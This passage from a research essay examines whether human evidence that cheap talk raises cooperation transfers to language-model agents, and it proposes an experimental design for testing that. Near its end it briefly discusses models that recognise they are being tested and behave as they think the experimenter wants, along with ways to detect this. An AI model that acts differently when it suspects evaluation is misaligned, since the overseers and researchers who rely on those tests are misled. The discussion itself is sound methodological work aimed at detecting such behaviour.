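Lorè and colleagues also intervened inside Qwen and Falcon while they played the prisoner's dilemma. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer its state is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these states after the friendly message and again after the selfish one. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, d, scaled to length one. They then took the model's state h at the moment of choice and removed the part that lies along d:

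h′ = h − (h · d)d.

The agents continued to exchange messages. Removing the direction from any of the first 18 of the 28 layers did not reliably increase switching. Removing it at layer 22 raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%, and removing it at layer 20 raised Falcon's by 58 percentage points. Qwen switched confidently between the two actions, much as silent Qwen agents do, with an average uncertainty about equal to that of a 97% to 3% choice.

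This is good evidence that steady play in these two models depends on something in their later layers that differs between a friendly and a selfish message, but weaker evidence about what that something is. The two messages also favour different actions, so the direction may represent "choose A" instead of anything about the partner. The researchers also did not test whether removing a random direction of the same kind would be equally disruptive.

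### Models that reason before they answer

All four models answered with a single letter. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the partner's sentence may be only a small part of the text it is responding to.

Two papers from 2025 found that reasoning lowers cooperation in public goods games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* tested GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, by prompting it to reason in a set number of steps before a one-shot, four-player game. Its cooperation rate fell by about 60% at five or six steps and didn't recover with more. At 15 steps, it cooperated in 33% of trials. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that models trained to reason also tend to become free-riders, which give little but benefit from the others' contributions.

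The GPT-4o result is especially useful because the same model gave both kinds of answer when only the prompt changed. A difference between two models could come from anything in their training. The likely explanation is that a few steps of reasoning are enough to reach the dominance argument for keeping the money.

Models that answer immediately may not work through the payoffs. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a ten-round public goods game. People contribute less as such a game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, yet they didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response that suits the general type of game instead of working one out from the details of the particular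 game. If so, a message might change their choice by making the game look like a different type.

Chupilkin's conflict game and Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game both let reasoning models talk, with mixed results. Neither experiment varied how long the models reasoned, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning weakens the effect of a message.

Reasoning needn't always work against cooperation, since GPT-5.2 cooperated readily with people in a repeated game where doing so paid.

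### The same rise from a different cause

S# shows that talk can raise cooperation for different reasons in different agents. Talk doubled joint cooperation both when people were paired with each other and when they were paired with S#, but S# has no term for guilt and no penalty for breaking its word. We know why S# responds to talk because its designers wrote the rule by which a proposal shortens its list of options.

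With language models, we have to infer the cause from behaviour, and Qwen's results in the harmony game are the most revealing. Talk raised its rate of choosing A, the cooperative action, from 50% to 94% in that game and from 44% to 91% in the prisoner's dilemma. The increases are almost the same, even though A always earns more in the harmony game and always earns less in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither shared expectations nor promise-keeping can explain the rise in the harmony game, because an agent there doesn't need to know what its partner will do and gains nothing by breaking a promise. A simpler explanation for both games is that messages stopped Qwen from alternating, and it then settled on A.

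It is less clear why Qwen settled on A. A was the better joint outcome in all four games, but it was also the first letter in every list of options, and the researchers didn't run the games with the letters swapped. Qwen's 47-point rise in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is close to the effect of talk among people, but some of it may come from a preference for the first option.

Falcon and Gemma look different. Talk raised their cooperation by 9 and 11 points in the prisoner's dilemma and by 6 and 12 in the snowdrift game. In both games, a player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Talk changed their cooperation by less than 2 points in the stag hunt and the harmony game, which offer no such temptation. Both models already cooperated at least 86% of the time in those two games, so they had less room to improve. But the pattern is compatible with messages making them less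 likely to exploit a partner, as promises do among people. The replays can't settle this because they measure how much each text steadied a choice, but not which action it favoured.

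## What would have to differ for the finding to fail

Using experiments with people to predict how AI agents will respond to talk requires some reason to think that people and agents are alike in the ways that matter. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem of extrapolation in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). The simplest approach, which he calls simple induction, is to assume that a cause works the same way in both populations unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that ignorance makes this inference look better justified, because someone who knows little about two populations knows of few differences between them.

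### Comparing the steps most likely to differ

Steel proposes comparative process tracing instead. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the population they can study, then compare that population with the one they want to draw conclusions about at the steps where the two are most likely to differ.

His main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but not, as far as researchers had found, in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, and deliberately exposing people in a trial would have been unethical. Trott recounts that researchers instead compared how the three species process the toxin. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The toxin also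 caused the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish. Rats were therefore a better guide to humans than mice.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that the most informative step is a late one that the whole effect must pass through, because any earlier difference that blocks the effect will show up there. The researchers therefore did not need to trace every step in humans.

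Cheap talk can raise cooperation by creating shared expectations or by helping a player judge her partner. Both channels fail if an AI agent's choice doesn't depend on what it expects its partner to do, however well the agent understands the messages. Researchers can test for this dependence without any talk, for example by telling an agent how often its partner has cooperated before. Promises need a separate test, because a person may keep her word whatever she expects her partner to do.

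This link may not work in every model. The Llama agents in the diner's dilemma rated one another's trustworthiness close to the lowest possible score while they were all cooperating.

Even when the comparison succeeds, it supports only the conclusion that the cause also promotes the effect in the new population, but not how large the effect is. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), a review of Steel's book, gives two conditions for this conclusion. The routes from cause to effect in the studied population must not have opposing effects, and at least some members of the new population must have a working route.

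The condition about opposite directions is hard for talk to meet. A message that honestly announces defection can lower the partner's cooperation. This may have happened among GPT-4o agents in the stag hunt. It seems to matter less for people, who mostly announce cooperation whether or not they mean it.

Russo also objects that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of outcomes. We could therefore correctly infer that talk raises cooperation among agents without learning anything about why. The algorithm S# is an example.

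### The extrapolator's circle

Steel designed his method to avoid what he calls the extrapolator's circle. To establish that agents respond to talk through the same mechanism as people, researchers would have to study how agents respond to talk, and they would then know the effect in agents without needing the human experiments. Comparing a few steps of the mechanism avoids the circle only if researchers can observe those steps without measuring the whole effect.

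Khosrowi argues that this works better for explaining something that has already happened than for predicting something new. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had developed cancer. He contrasts this with a plan to hand out mosquito nets in a place that has never had any. The nets prevent malaria only if people install them properly, and some may use them for fishing instead. Local statistics can't show how people will use the nets, because nobody there has one yet. Researchers could ask residents what they would do with a net, or test whether the insecticide kills the local mosquitoes, but neither would give the size of the effect.

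AI agents are unusual because experimenters can often run them directly, cheaply and as many times as they like. The best way to learn how a particular model responds to talk in a particular game is therefore to test it. The human finding is more useful for situations that nobody has tested, such as a model that doesn't exist yet or a meeting between agents whose owners keep their instructions secret. The problem of circularity returns in those cases, because a test on one model shows how another will behave only if the two are alike in the relevant steps.

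### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers usually list threats to a generalisation and rarely state the assumptions that would justify it. They suggest that listing threats looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites criticism. Their mathematical theory starts from the assumptions and works out whether experiments in one population, combined with observations from another, can determine the effect in the second.

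In the simplest case, the answer is the transport formula:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

Here x is whether the players can talk, y is whether a player cooperates, and z is the player's type, such as selfish or conditionally cooperative. do(x) means that an experimenter sets x instead of just observing it. P stands for probabilities in the original population, P∗ for those in the new one, and Σ_z for a sum over all types. Researchers take each type's cooperation rate from the original experiment and average these rates, weighting each by that type's share of the new population. They do this once for games with talk and once for games without it, and the difference is the predicted effect of communication.

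Suppose talk raises cooperation by 50 points among conditional cooperators and by 10 among selfish players. If 60% of the original population are conditional cooperators, the average effect is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 points. If only 20% of the new population are, the predicted average effect is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 points.

The prediction assumes that each type responds to talk in the same way in both populations. If conditional cooperators in the new population gain only 5 points from talk, the true effect is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 points, half the prediction. Counting the types more accurately wouldn't correct this error, because it comes from how one type responds.

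The error can even make the prediction the opposite of what happens. Khosrowi imagines an experiment in which extra tuition helps pupils benefit from schooling. In another population, classmates stigmatise pupils who need tuition, so tuition makes their results worse. Someone who adjusted only for the amount of tuition would wrongly expect more tuition to bring better results there.

Pearl and Bareinboim mark suspected differences between two populations on a causal diagram. The location of those differences determines which formula, if any, can carry an experimental result from one population to the other. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), for example, gives separate formulas for populations that differ in age and for populations of the same ages that differ in how another variable depends on age. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) identifies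 the pattern that rules out any formula, which is present when people and AI agents may differ in how cooperation itself depends on talk. Researchers then can't work out the effect among agents from the human experiments, and they need evidence about that dependence from the agents themselves.

The finding could fail for language-model agents if they don't respond to messages as conditionally cooperative people do. Labeling an agent a conditional cooperator in its prompt doesn't guarantee that it will respond that way.

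### What each channel requires

The table sets out what an agent would need for each human channel to work, and how a failure would look.

| Channel | What the agent must do | What would break it | What researchers would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared expectations | Update its forecast of the partner's choice from the conversation, and act on the forecast | It loses track of the plan before choosing, or makes the same choice whatever it expects | Talk changes its forecasts but not its choices |
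| Promises | Become more willing to cooperate after promising to, even though defecting pays | It gives weight only to payoffs, or repeats whatever action its prompt mentions | It promises and then defects in one-shot games, or honours another agent's promise as readily as its own |
| Norms | Apply the group's rule to new circumstances, expecting others to do the same | It copies the majority or the last number mentioned | It keeps to an agreed catch after the stock has shrunk, or follows the majority when nobody has stated a rule |
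| Judging the partner | Tell likely cooperators from likely defectors, and treat them differently | All partners write alike, or it trusts everyone equally | Its forecasts are no more accurate after talk, or it cooperates just as often with partners it expects to defect |

For people, researchers have measured some of these steps directly. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) found that players who could talk put a higher probability on their partner cooperating than players who could not. Even with talk, cooperation in later games still depended on how much a player earned by cooperating while the partner defected. This makes sense if talk reduces the risk of cooperating without removing it. If an agent's cooperation after talk didn't depend on that payoff, talk either made the agent certain that its partner would cooperate or affected its choice in some other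 way.

An agent that considers only payoffs would resemble the simulated players in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025). In those simulations, as in a similar model by Song and colleagues, talk raised cooperation when players interacted within a network, so talk could still have an effect even if promises did not.

In the treatment with one chat per game, Anwar and Georgalos found that participants cooperated in 94.6% of the decisions that followed a proposal to cooperate, only 0.4 points more than after other messages. This is weak evidence that the content of the conversation made no difference, because participants cooperated so often after any message that proposals had little room to raise the rate, and a message without a proposal could still come from a conversation that contained one. Between people, the difference was 7 points, which could also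 be due to chance.

### If talk left expectations unchanged

The Amsterdam experiment gives a rough idea of how much a missing channel could reduce the effect of talk. Talk raised cooperation there by 56 percentage points, from 21% to 77%, and He and colleagues attribute about 74% of this increase to type recognition and 26% to commitment. Suppose an agent resembles these people in every way except that it lacks type recognition. If the channels simply add up, talk would raise the agent's cooperation by 0.26 × 56, or about 15 points, from 21% to about 36%.

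Since the 74% covers every change in beliefs about the partner, nothing this agent heard, including a promise, could affect what it expected its partner to do.

There is no guarantee that the channels add up. The estimate uses three of the four combinations below:

| | Beliefs as they were without talk | Beliefs as they were after talk |
|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | 21% (observed) | 62.4% (estimated) |
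| With commitment | Unknown | 77% (observed) |

The agent belongs in the cell whose cooperation rate is unknown. Adding 14.6 points to 21% gives 35.6%, but that assumes commitment has the same effect whatever people believe. If people feel bound by a promise only when they expect their partner to keep one too, the rate could be 21%, and none of the effect would remain. If a promise alone were enough, the rate could be 77%, and losing type recognition would not reduce cooperation.

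In a repeated game, one extra defection early on can provoke others, so a missing channel could reduce cooperation by more than that channel contributes in a one-shot game.

Talk may also affect agents through a mechanism that people lack. Messages raised Qwen's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 47 points, apparently in large part by stopping it from alternating between the two actions. If a mechanism like this added 41 points to the 15 that remained, the total would again be 56. Researchers who measured only the total would conclude that the human finding had transferred perfectly, but the match would disappear in any setting where the agent didn't alternate to begin with.

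### Do models inherit human responses?

One reason to expect agents to respond to talk as people do is that language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people make promises, keep them and resent those who break them. A model trained on such text might respond to a promise as a person would, without anyone having designed it to. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, give a similar reason for asking whether models share people's departures from rational play.

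The finding could fail if models learn what a cooperative conversation looks like without acquiring what makes people cooperate. Developers also train models to be helpful assistants, which differ from typical people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, note that this training may reduce varied human preferences to a narrower range of behaviour.

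Experiments with talk can't easily settle the matter, because the conversations would sound human under either argument. Human effects that involve no talk are a useful check, because if models have inherited the way people decide, they should reproduce these effects too. The three studies below mainly test whether models could stand in for human participants, but a mismatch is equally a problem for predicting models' behavior from human results.

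### Fixed and changing partners

People cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) describes a 100-round human experiment in which cooperation averaged 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed between rounds.

Gao and Raffo gave five small models the same payoffs and called the two actions "blue" and "yellow", so the models would be less likely to recognise the game. When partners changed, cooperation among people fell by nearly 28 points, and no model's cooperation fell nearly as much. Gemma's fell most, from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon stayed above 87%. Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%.

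The experiment is a weak test. Gao and Raffo did not repeat it with independent runs. In the condition with changing partners, they told the agent that its opponent would change, but it played against an agent with no memory rather than a series of partners with their own histories. Qwen may also have chosen blue, the cooperative action, because the prompt listed it before yellow.

Without messages, what appears to be the same Qwen model cooperated only 44% of the time in the experiment by Lorè and colleagues, but every time in this one. Talk could not raise the second rate, so the effect of communication on a single model can range from large to zero depending on the prompt and payoffs.

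Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues provide a second test of changing partners, with more than 600 people on each of two networks. Everyone on the lattice had 4 neighbours, while people on the uneven network had between 2 and 16. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, and someone who defected on a cooperator earned 10. Players earned nothing otherwise. The neighbours either stayed the same or changed every round.

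| Average cooperation | People, fixed neighbours | People, changing neighbours | Llama 4, fixed neighbours | Llama 4, changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

People cooperated about 8 points less on both networks when their neighbours changed. Llama 4 matched the direction of this effect only on the lattice, where it cooperated 5 points less. On the uneven network, it cooperated 5 points more.

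### Group totals and individual choices

The researchers had tested nine open-weight models on the lattice and chosen Llama 4 because its overall level of cooperation was closest to the human level, so some agreement in the totals was to be expected. Llama 4 also reproduced the pattern of human cooperation over time, which fell early and then levelled off.

Its individual agents were less like people. On the lattice, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 points among people but only 7 among agents. Some people steadily cooperated and others steadily defected, while most agents cooperated at close to the average rate. The spread was much closer on the uneven network, at 16 points for people and 15 for agents.

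The agents also responded differently to their neighbours than people did. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how likely a player was to cooperate given how many neighbours had just cooperated. Among lattice players who had just cooperated themselves, the agents' rates differed from the human rates by an average of 39 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced the gap to 25 points.

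This mismatch matters for cheap talk because the shared-expectations channel depends on something close to reacting to what others have done. If agents respond differently than people do to neighbours they have seen cooperate, they may also respond differently to a partner who has promised to cooperate. The result removes one reason to expect a communication effect as large as the one in people, but doesn't rule it out.

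### The chance of another round

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models respond as people do to the chance that the game will continue. Mutual cooperation earned 65 points, mutual defection earned 35, and defecting on a cooperator earned 100. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation between selfish players if the continuation probability is at least (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54. The increase in that probability from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore makes it possible for selfish players to sustain cooperation.

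| Continuation probability | People | All six models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 33.3% | 31.2% | 3.1% | 100% | 62.5% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 27.4% | 38.4% | 48.4% | 22.7% | 100% | 65.2% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | 37.6% | 37.8% | 36.6% | 13.5% | 98.7% | 65.9% | 4.3% | 0.8% |

Human cooperation rose by 10 points over that step, while the models' average barely moved. At 0.75, the two averages are almost identical, so an experiment at that value alone would have suggested an excellent match. The models' average includes Claude 3.5, which nearly always cooperated and so had little room to rise, and DeepSeek-R1 and o1, which nearly always defected and so had little room to fall. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had more room to change, but their cooperation fell when the chance of another round rose from 0.5 to 0.75.

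The models also responded to wording that didn't change the incentives. A game with a zero chance of another round is the same as a game that lasts one round, and people treated the two alike, cooperating 9% and 10% of the time. Claude 3.5 cooperated 100% of the time when it was told there was a zero chance of continuing and 37.5% when it was told there would be one round. Zheng and colleagues suggest that any mention of a possible future may lead models to cooperate.

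Together, these results suggest that models pick up human associations with words more readily than human responses to incentives. A model might therefore respond to "let's both cooperate" much as people do, even if it ignores the probability that the game continues. But it could also keep responding that way where people would stop trusting the message. Talk would then raise cooperation among models as it does among people, though the effect would not depend on the same conditions.

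### How old the tested models are

All the models in these three studies predate GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which took part in some of the experiments with talk. Zheng and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025. Gao and Raffo used small ones, and the newest in the network study, Llama 4 and Qwen3, date from 2025. Newer models may respond better to incentives. Even without chat, GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat against people, which means it reacted to its partner's moves. But that experiment didn't vary the continuation probability or change partners between rounds, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 would reproduce the human effects that the older models missed.

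## How to design a test

Crandall and colleagues measured the effect of talk among people and among copies of S# in the same games. None of the language-model experiments described so far measured it in both people and models, so the human figure for comparison has to come from a study with different payoffs, instructions or players. A single study could remove those differences by testing people and models in the same games.

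### The core comparison

A suitable game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anwar and Georgalos used, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 points and a 0.8 probability of another round. Half of the pairs play without communicating. In the other half, each player writes one message of up to 50 words before the first round, and the software shows both messages at the same time. Players may write anything, including a promise.

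People play with people, each language model plays with a copy of itself, and learning agents play with learning agents. Some pairs of people play in silence, so that the test can measure how communication affects cooperation among people. Anwar and Georgalos's experiment had no such pairs.

The main outcome is whether a player cooperates in the first round, before anyone's behaviour can influence anyone else's. The quantity of interest is

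D = (agents' rate with talk − agents' rate without) − (people's rate with talk − people's rate without).

If talk raises cooperation from 50% to 70% among agents and from 40% to 75% among people, then D, the increase among agents minus the increase among people, is 20 − 35 = −15 percentage points. In this case, talk raises cooperation in both groups, but by less among agents.

The test should include some language models whose long reasoning researchers can switch off. Each of these models can then play with and without it, so differences in training don't affect the comparison. Potter and colleagues found that more similar models cooperate more, so pairs of different models should form a separate arm.

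A learning agent can't read instructions, so researchers have to decide before training whether it gets a message channel, then compare agents trained with and without one. Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, is an obvious candidate. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2026 study by Kasberger, Martin, Normann and Werner that compared Q-learners with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation depended on the same economic factors in both groups, though the algorithms cooperated less when cooperation was risky.

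People and language models can read the same instructions and answer the same comprehension questions, such as what a player earns by cooperating with a defector. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, recommend such questions for complex tasks. Nearly all of the twelve published experiments on language models that they reviewed had left out these questions.

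The study should also have each model state its choice on a separate, labelled line. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared the decisions that models announced in a poker game with the moves they made. When a program searched the models' free text for their decisions, it found a mismatch 26% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, often because it had picked up an option that the model mentioned and then rejected. With a labelled line, the mismatch was under 2% for both. In a study of promises, such an error would look like a broken promise, and 22% to 26% is close to the share of promises that people break.

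### Payoffs that leave room to move

With these payoffs, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of nearly every game without messages, so the study would find almost no effect even if the model acted on every message. If an agent never cooperates without messages, its cooperation can rise but not fall, which matters when some messages give it a reason to defect.

The researchers should therefore run a pilot without talk to find payoffs at which people and most of the models cooperate perhaps 30% to 70% of the time. They could lower cooperation by raising the payoff for mutual defection. If it rises from 17 points to 24, a player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection should pick grim trigger only if the partner is more than 59% likely to do so, up from 27%. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, because it requires a continuation probability of (37 − 30)/(37 − 24) = 0.54, which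 is below the game's 0.8.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) offers four ready-made prisoner's dilemmas. In three of them, mutual cooperation earns 3, mutual defection earns 1, and defecting on a cooperator earns 5, 6 or 7. The fourth, labelled "mild", lowers the payoff for defecting on a cooperator to 4 but raises the payoff for mutual defection to 2. Its K index is 1/4, compared with 2/5 for the standard version, and by that measure its players' interests conflict the most of the four. A pilot is therefore a better guide than the labels for choosing among the games.

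People and agents must play the same game, with the payoffs the pilot suggests. The effect of talk depends on how sharply the players' interests conflict, so giving the models a harsher game than the people would by itself produce a difference. If a model's cooperation rate stays near 0% or 100% in every version of the game, the study can show little about how the model responds to talk.

A test should report its results in percentage points, because standardised effects can mislead when agents hardly vary. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) let people and models share up to 30 cents with a person described in one of two ways. For both people and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the median gift was 0 cents under one description and 15 under the other. But Claude gave the same amount in every run of a given condition, so its standardised effect was 1.00, the maximum, while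 the human effect was 0.42.

### Controlling what the players read

Even if D were zero, talk might work for different reasons in people and AI agents. *Representation Without Control* (2026) raises this problem for human biases in general.

A significant effect in a model is weak evidence that people would show the same effect. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss a comparison covering 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A test of cheap talk therefore needs conditions in which people should barely respond, to see whether the models respond anyway.

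These extra arms use the same payoffs for a single round, where a selfish player has no reason to cooperate or keep a promise.

| What happens before the choice | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | |
| The player writes a message that nobody will read | Nothing | Writing |
| The player does this and reads an unrelated text of ordinary message length | Writing only | Extra text |
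| The player does this and reads a message from another game, labelled as such | Unrelated text | Cooperative language |
| The partners read each other's real messages | Message from another game | Contact with this partner |

The last comparison combines the effect of hearing from the partner with the effect of knowing that the partner has read one's message. Separating these effects requires the partner switch described below.

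*The Memory Curse* (2026) shows how to change content while keeping length constant. It gave models a history of 80 rounds and replaced most of the real rounds with invented ones in which both sides had cooperated. Cooperation recovered in most models even though the history was just as long, so the problem had been its content. Lorè and colleagues applied a similar control to messages in their dummy-text replays, but they measured how steadily an agent played rather than whether it cooperated, which the proposed test would measure.

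If an unrelated text raises a model's cooperation by 15 points and the partner's real message raises it by 20, three-quarters of the message's effect has nothing to do with what the partner said. The unrelated text should have little effect on people.

The instructions can bias the results before any player sends a message. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives the example of a model that is told a product costs $8 instead of $5 and assumes that the whole market has changed. Similarly, a model told that it may exchange messages could infer that the experimenter expects cooperation. To prevent this, every player should read the same description of all the experiment's arms and then be told which one applies.

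### Who made the promise, and to whom

Researchers could test whether a model treats a promise assigned to it, like those in the study by Shi and colleagues, the same way as one it wrote. They could give promises written by agents, word for word, to fresh copies of the same model, with a note that the experimenter made the announcement on the copy's behalf. If the copies cooperate as often as the agents that wrote the promises, authorship doesn't affect how often the model cooperates.

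People who choose to make a promise are probably more cooperative to begin with than people who are assigned one at random, which biases a comparison between them. This matters less for language models, because two copies given identical text are the same system in the same state. The copy that wrote the promise differs only in what else its prompt contains, such as its earlier reasoning, so researchers should either remove that reasoning from both prompts or include it in both.

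Vanberg's partner switch avoids the flaw in tests on people too, since the decision-maker is randomly assigned to keep or change partners only after the promise. Only the decision-maker chooses, so that choice can't depend on a guess about what the partner will do.

The switch needs a third condition for agents. After a decision-maker promises to choose the generous action, it is randomly assigned to keep its partner, get a new partner who received a promise from another agent, or get a new partner who received no promise. The decision-maker learns which happened, and its prompt always includes its own conversation and one other. It then estimates what its current partner expects before choosing an action.

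The four explanations predict different patterns of generous choices:

| What drives the choice | Same partner | New partner, promised by another agent | New partner, no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference for keeping one's word | High | Low | Low |
| Guilt aversion | High | High | Low |
| Repeating the promise in the prompt | High | High | High |
| Own payoff only | Low | Low | Low |

Without the third condition, the test could not distinguish guilt aversion from repetition. In Vanberg's experiment, people's choices fell between the first two rows. The agents' results may be mixed in the same way, so the sizes of the gaps matter as much as the order.

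### Beliefs before choices

Before choosing, players in all arms should say how likely they think their partner is to cooperate. If they said it afterwards, they could adjust their answer to fit their choice, as some people in Amsterdam could.

Asking players for their beliefs before they choose may affect their choices, because the question may make them think harder about the partner. A language model's answer also becomes part of the text it bases its choice on. Experimenters can avoid this by copying the conversation and asking one copy for its belief and the other for its choice. They can't copy a person, so a random half of the people should choose without being asked.

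If talk works through shared expectations, a real message should change the player's belief about what its partner will do, and in the repeated game that belief should change the player's choice. A message labelled as coming from another game should change both much less.

If players use talk to judge their partners, their beliefs should become more accurate as well as more optimistic, as they did in Amsterdam. A model that plays with copies of itself may meet hardly any defectors, so this test needs pairs of different models, or agents with different private instructions.

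Promises should raise cooperation even among players who hold the same beliefs, and most clearly when they keep the same partner.

Testing whether talk creates a norm requires a group. Four players with 20 points each could discuss how much to put into a common pool, and the experimenter could then raise everyone's endowment to 30 before they choose. If the group agreed that everyone should give half, a player who follows the rule would now give 15, while one who repeats the number from the discussion would give 10. Adding a fifth player who reads the discussion without joining it would test whether players also follow a rule they did not help make.

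### Recall, wording and signs of a test

Neutral action labels, such as the "blue" and "yellow" that Gao and Raffo used, probably don't stop a model from recognising the game and reproducing what it has read about it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the prompt from an experiment on social conventions and asked whether it reminded them of anything in social science. Although the prompt did not name the game, most models recognised a coordination game and identified the best move after a success.

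Asking takes little effort, and this study should ask a separate copy of each model so that the question can't influence play. It should also include payoffs for which the famous result gives the wrong answer. For example, if defecting on a cooperator earns 27 instead of 37, and cooperating with a defector earns 20 instead of nothing, cooperation earns more whatever the partner does. A player who follows the payoffs has no use for talk in that game. If talk raises a model's cooperation as much there as in the dilemma, as it did for Qwen, its choices don't reflect the temptation to defect.

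Small changes to a test can reveal that a model has memorized the answer. Lin describes a test of whether GPT-4 understood that a character held a false belief. The model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when the story placed an object on a box instead of in it.

A model that cooperates because it has memorized the experiments might stop doing so when the same dilemma appears in a long dispute over delivery dates. Prior knowledge can affect how people play too. Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

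A prompt's wording can shift cooperation by more than talk usually does. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this description was a bulleted list than when it was plain prose. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. How the prompt displayed past rounds made little difference.

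The effect of talk might persist despite these shifts in the cooperation rate. If a bulleted list lowered cooperation by 20 points both with and without talk, the effect of talk would stay the same. A shift of 76 points, however, takes an agent close to 0% or 100% cooperation, where talk has little room to move the rate in one direction. The study should therefore write the instructions in perhaps six ways, vary the order of the two actions, and run every version with and without talk.

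Ye and colleagues suggest stating beforehand which changes should affect the result. Changing the continuation probability should, so an effect of talk that appears only at 0.8 is a finding with limited scope. If the effect depends on whether the prompt uses bullet points, which should not matter, it is more evidence about the prompt than about talk.

A model may also work out that it is in an experiment and behave as it thinks the experimenter wants. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out that the answer format alone can reveal the experiment's purpose. When they replaced open answers with multiple choice, the models' decisions changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task.

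Researchers can search a model's reasoning for words such as "experiment" or "evaluation", which may show that it suspects a test, but they shouldn't drop the runs in which these words appear. An invitation to exchange messages may arouse suspicion, so dropping those runs could remove different kinds of run from the conditions with and without messages. A better approach would be to give half the agents a realistic version of the game with the same payoffs, such as one about two purchasing agents that share a supplier. If communication has a similar effect in both versions, suspicion is less likely to explain it.

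### What the agents play for

People in the study earn money for their points. A language model can't spend money, so an "incentive" for it is only a sentence in the prompt. Of the twelve experiments that Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed, four included a hypothetical payment scheme, six did not, and two included one for only some tasks. In their own tests, removing the scheme made no substantial difference to how consistently models allocated a budget. Those tasks involved no promises, so the result may not hold in a test of cheap talk.

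In the main comparison, models should get the same payment rule as people, such as "You will receive eight pence per point", without an instruction to maximise their payout. A second version can add that instruction to measure how many of the broken promises result from it.

A learning agent's incentive is its reward, which changes how it behaves next time. An agent trained on the sum of both players' rewards behaves differently from one trained only on its own, as the results for self-interested and prosocial negotiators showed. The main comparison should therefore reward each learner only for its own points.

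### Why 200 runs are not 200 subjects

Running one model 200 times is not equivalent to testing 200 people with different histories, because every run uses the same weights. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that fresh runs may be independent draws from one model's range of answers, but are not independent in the way that people are. For example, GPT-4o gave away exactly half of its money in all 100 runs of a sharing task by Wang, Yao and colleagues. Repeating the task showed that the model was consistent, but not how other models behave.

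The standard error of the average effect across models makes the problem visible:

SE = √(t²/M + s²/(Mm)).

Here M is the number of models, and m is the number of runs of each model in each condition. The standard deviation of the true communication effect across models is t, and s² is the variance due to chance within a model. A yes-or-no choice near 50% has a variance of 0.25, and the effect is a difference between two conditions, so s² is about 0.5.

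A reasonable guess for t is 0.30, or 30 percentage points. In Lorè and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, talk raised cooperation by 47, 28, 9 and 11 points in the four models, a standard deviation of about 18 points. For the public messages in Seyedin and colleagues' six models, the standard deviation is about 37 points.

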